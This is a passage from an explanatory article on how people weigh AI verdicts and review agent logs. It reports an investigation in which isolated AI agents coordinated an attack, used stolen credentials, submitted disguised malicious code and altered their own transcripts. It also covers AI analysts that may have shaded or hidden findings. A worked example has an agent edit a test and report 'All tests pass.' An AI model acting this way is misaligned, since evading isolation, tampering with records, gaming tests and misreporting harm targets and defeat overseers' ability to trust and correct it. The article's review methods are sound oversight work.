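They also moved further from the detector's more confident verdicts. The scale partly explains this, because someone who ignored the detector and always chose the middle would move furthest from its most extreme verdicts. But it doesn't explain why people resisted verdicts of lying so much more than verdicts of honesty. They may have assumed that most people tell the truth, or been reluctant to call someone a liar.

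With the accurate detector, participants' judgements had an area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, these correspond to d′ values of about 1.0 and 1.8. With the inaccurate detector, participants scored 0.57 (a d′ of about 0.25), almost the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for unaided people. The accurate detector therefore seems to have made people much better at spotting lies, but they would have done better still by accepting all its verdicts.

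This looks like the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found, since their raters followed the AI too often. The tasks differed in many ways, so accusations may not be the only reason the results differed. In either case, people given only a verdict have to guess when to trust it.

Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority verdict of human raters otherwise. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the human raters also saw the search results and quotations. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the method might be less accurate on new ones. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, which wasn't true of the model that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested.

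### Using AI to read thousands of logs

Sometimes people can't read the logs without AI help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, plus about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used.

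The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They tried to check important findings themselves, but short passages were hard to understand without a lot of the surrounding text. The analysis was also often hard to follow and didn't always put the most important findings first. In practice, they had to take much of it on trust.

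Some of the AI analysts' mistakes were ordinary. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice the missing data for some time, and expect there are other errors they never found.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, but the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it. The second review made the problem worse, as one would expect if the two analysts, which were the same model, shared a bias.

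The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysts were deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

Even the transcripts weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. Their automated search also missed some cases they already knew about.

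Some of their checks depended less on the analysts' judgement. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that sent each one. They also tested their method of estimating when actions happened against 20 exact times OpenAI retrieved. Checks like these are useful because each has a clear answer, and a random sample also covers material no analyst thought was important.

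Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no person could have read that much in six days, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread. The researchers had no transcripts in which the agents' motives were known, so nobody can say how much the AI help improved their judgement.

It is safer to have an AI reader find passages and give their exact location, and to leave the verdict to a person. *Transect* (2026) turns long transcripts into reports that link back to the original text, and warns that people may read too much into the confident labels that AI scanners produce. Links would have helped with the malicious code, because a reader could have compared the analyst's description with what the agent did. They wouldn't reveal an incident that the analyst didn't mention.

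### Reviewing the edited test

The steps below apply these remedies to the delivery-charge example. The function returns 12, the original test expects 10, and the agent reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." Suppose the price list sets the charge at 10. The last column shows which steps researchers have tried on agents' records and which they have tried only on AI answers or borrowed from other fields.

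| Step | What the developer does | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what a correct result requires before reading the report. | Looks up the price and notes that the function should return 10. | AI advice. Committing to an answer first can reduce acceptance of wrong advice. |
| 2. Read the log before the report or the agent's reasoning. | Finds that entry 3 edits the test and that no entry edits the code. | The order is borrowed from forensics. Hiding an AI's verdict has been tried on AI answers. |
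| 3. Write down observations before inferences. | Writes "Entry 3 changes 10 to 12" and leaves out "cheated". | Agent records, for agreement between raters. Its effect on accuracy is unknown. |
| 4. Match the report's claims to the log, then list edits that no claim mentions. | Matches "All tests pass" to entry 4, finds no repair to match "Fixed", and lists entry 3. | Agent records for the links, which saved time but caught no more errors. The list of unmentioned edits seems to be untested. |
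| 5. Check the result against something the agent didn't write. | Runs the function, gets 12, and compares it with the price list. | Agent-written code. People found defects this way, but no experiment compared them with people told not to do it. |
| 6. Rate how well each explanation predicts the log before choosing one. | Considers cheating, a misread task and a belief that the test was wrong. | Borrowed from psychology. |
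| 7. Rerun the agent with one thing changed. | Adds "Do not edit tests" and sees what it does. | Agent records. |
| 8. Ask a second person to judge without seeing the first verdict. | Gives a colleague the request, the log and the price list. | AI answers, where majority verdicts were more accurate. |

The developer can reject the work at step 5, restore the old test and have the code repaired without deciding whether the agent was dishonest. Steps 6 to 8 are worth the time only if somebody needs to know why the agent edited the test, for example to decide whether to let it work on the billing system.

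If the price list had shown 12, the developer would keep the new test, but the review should still record that the report did not mention the edit.

If the log has several hundred entries, the developer could ask an AI system to list every edit and command with its entry number, then compare that list with the files that actually changed. The developer should also read a few randomly chosen stretches of the log where the AI reported nothing of interest. If the agent could have altered its own log, the developer should get the list of changed files from a system the agent can't write to.
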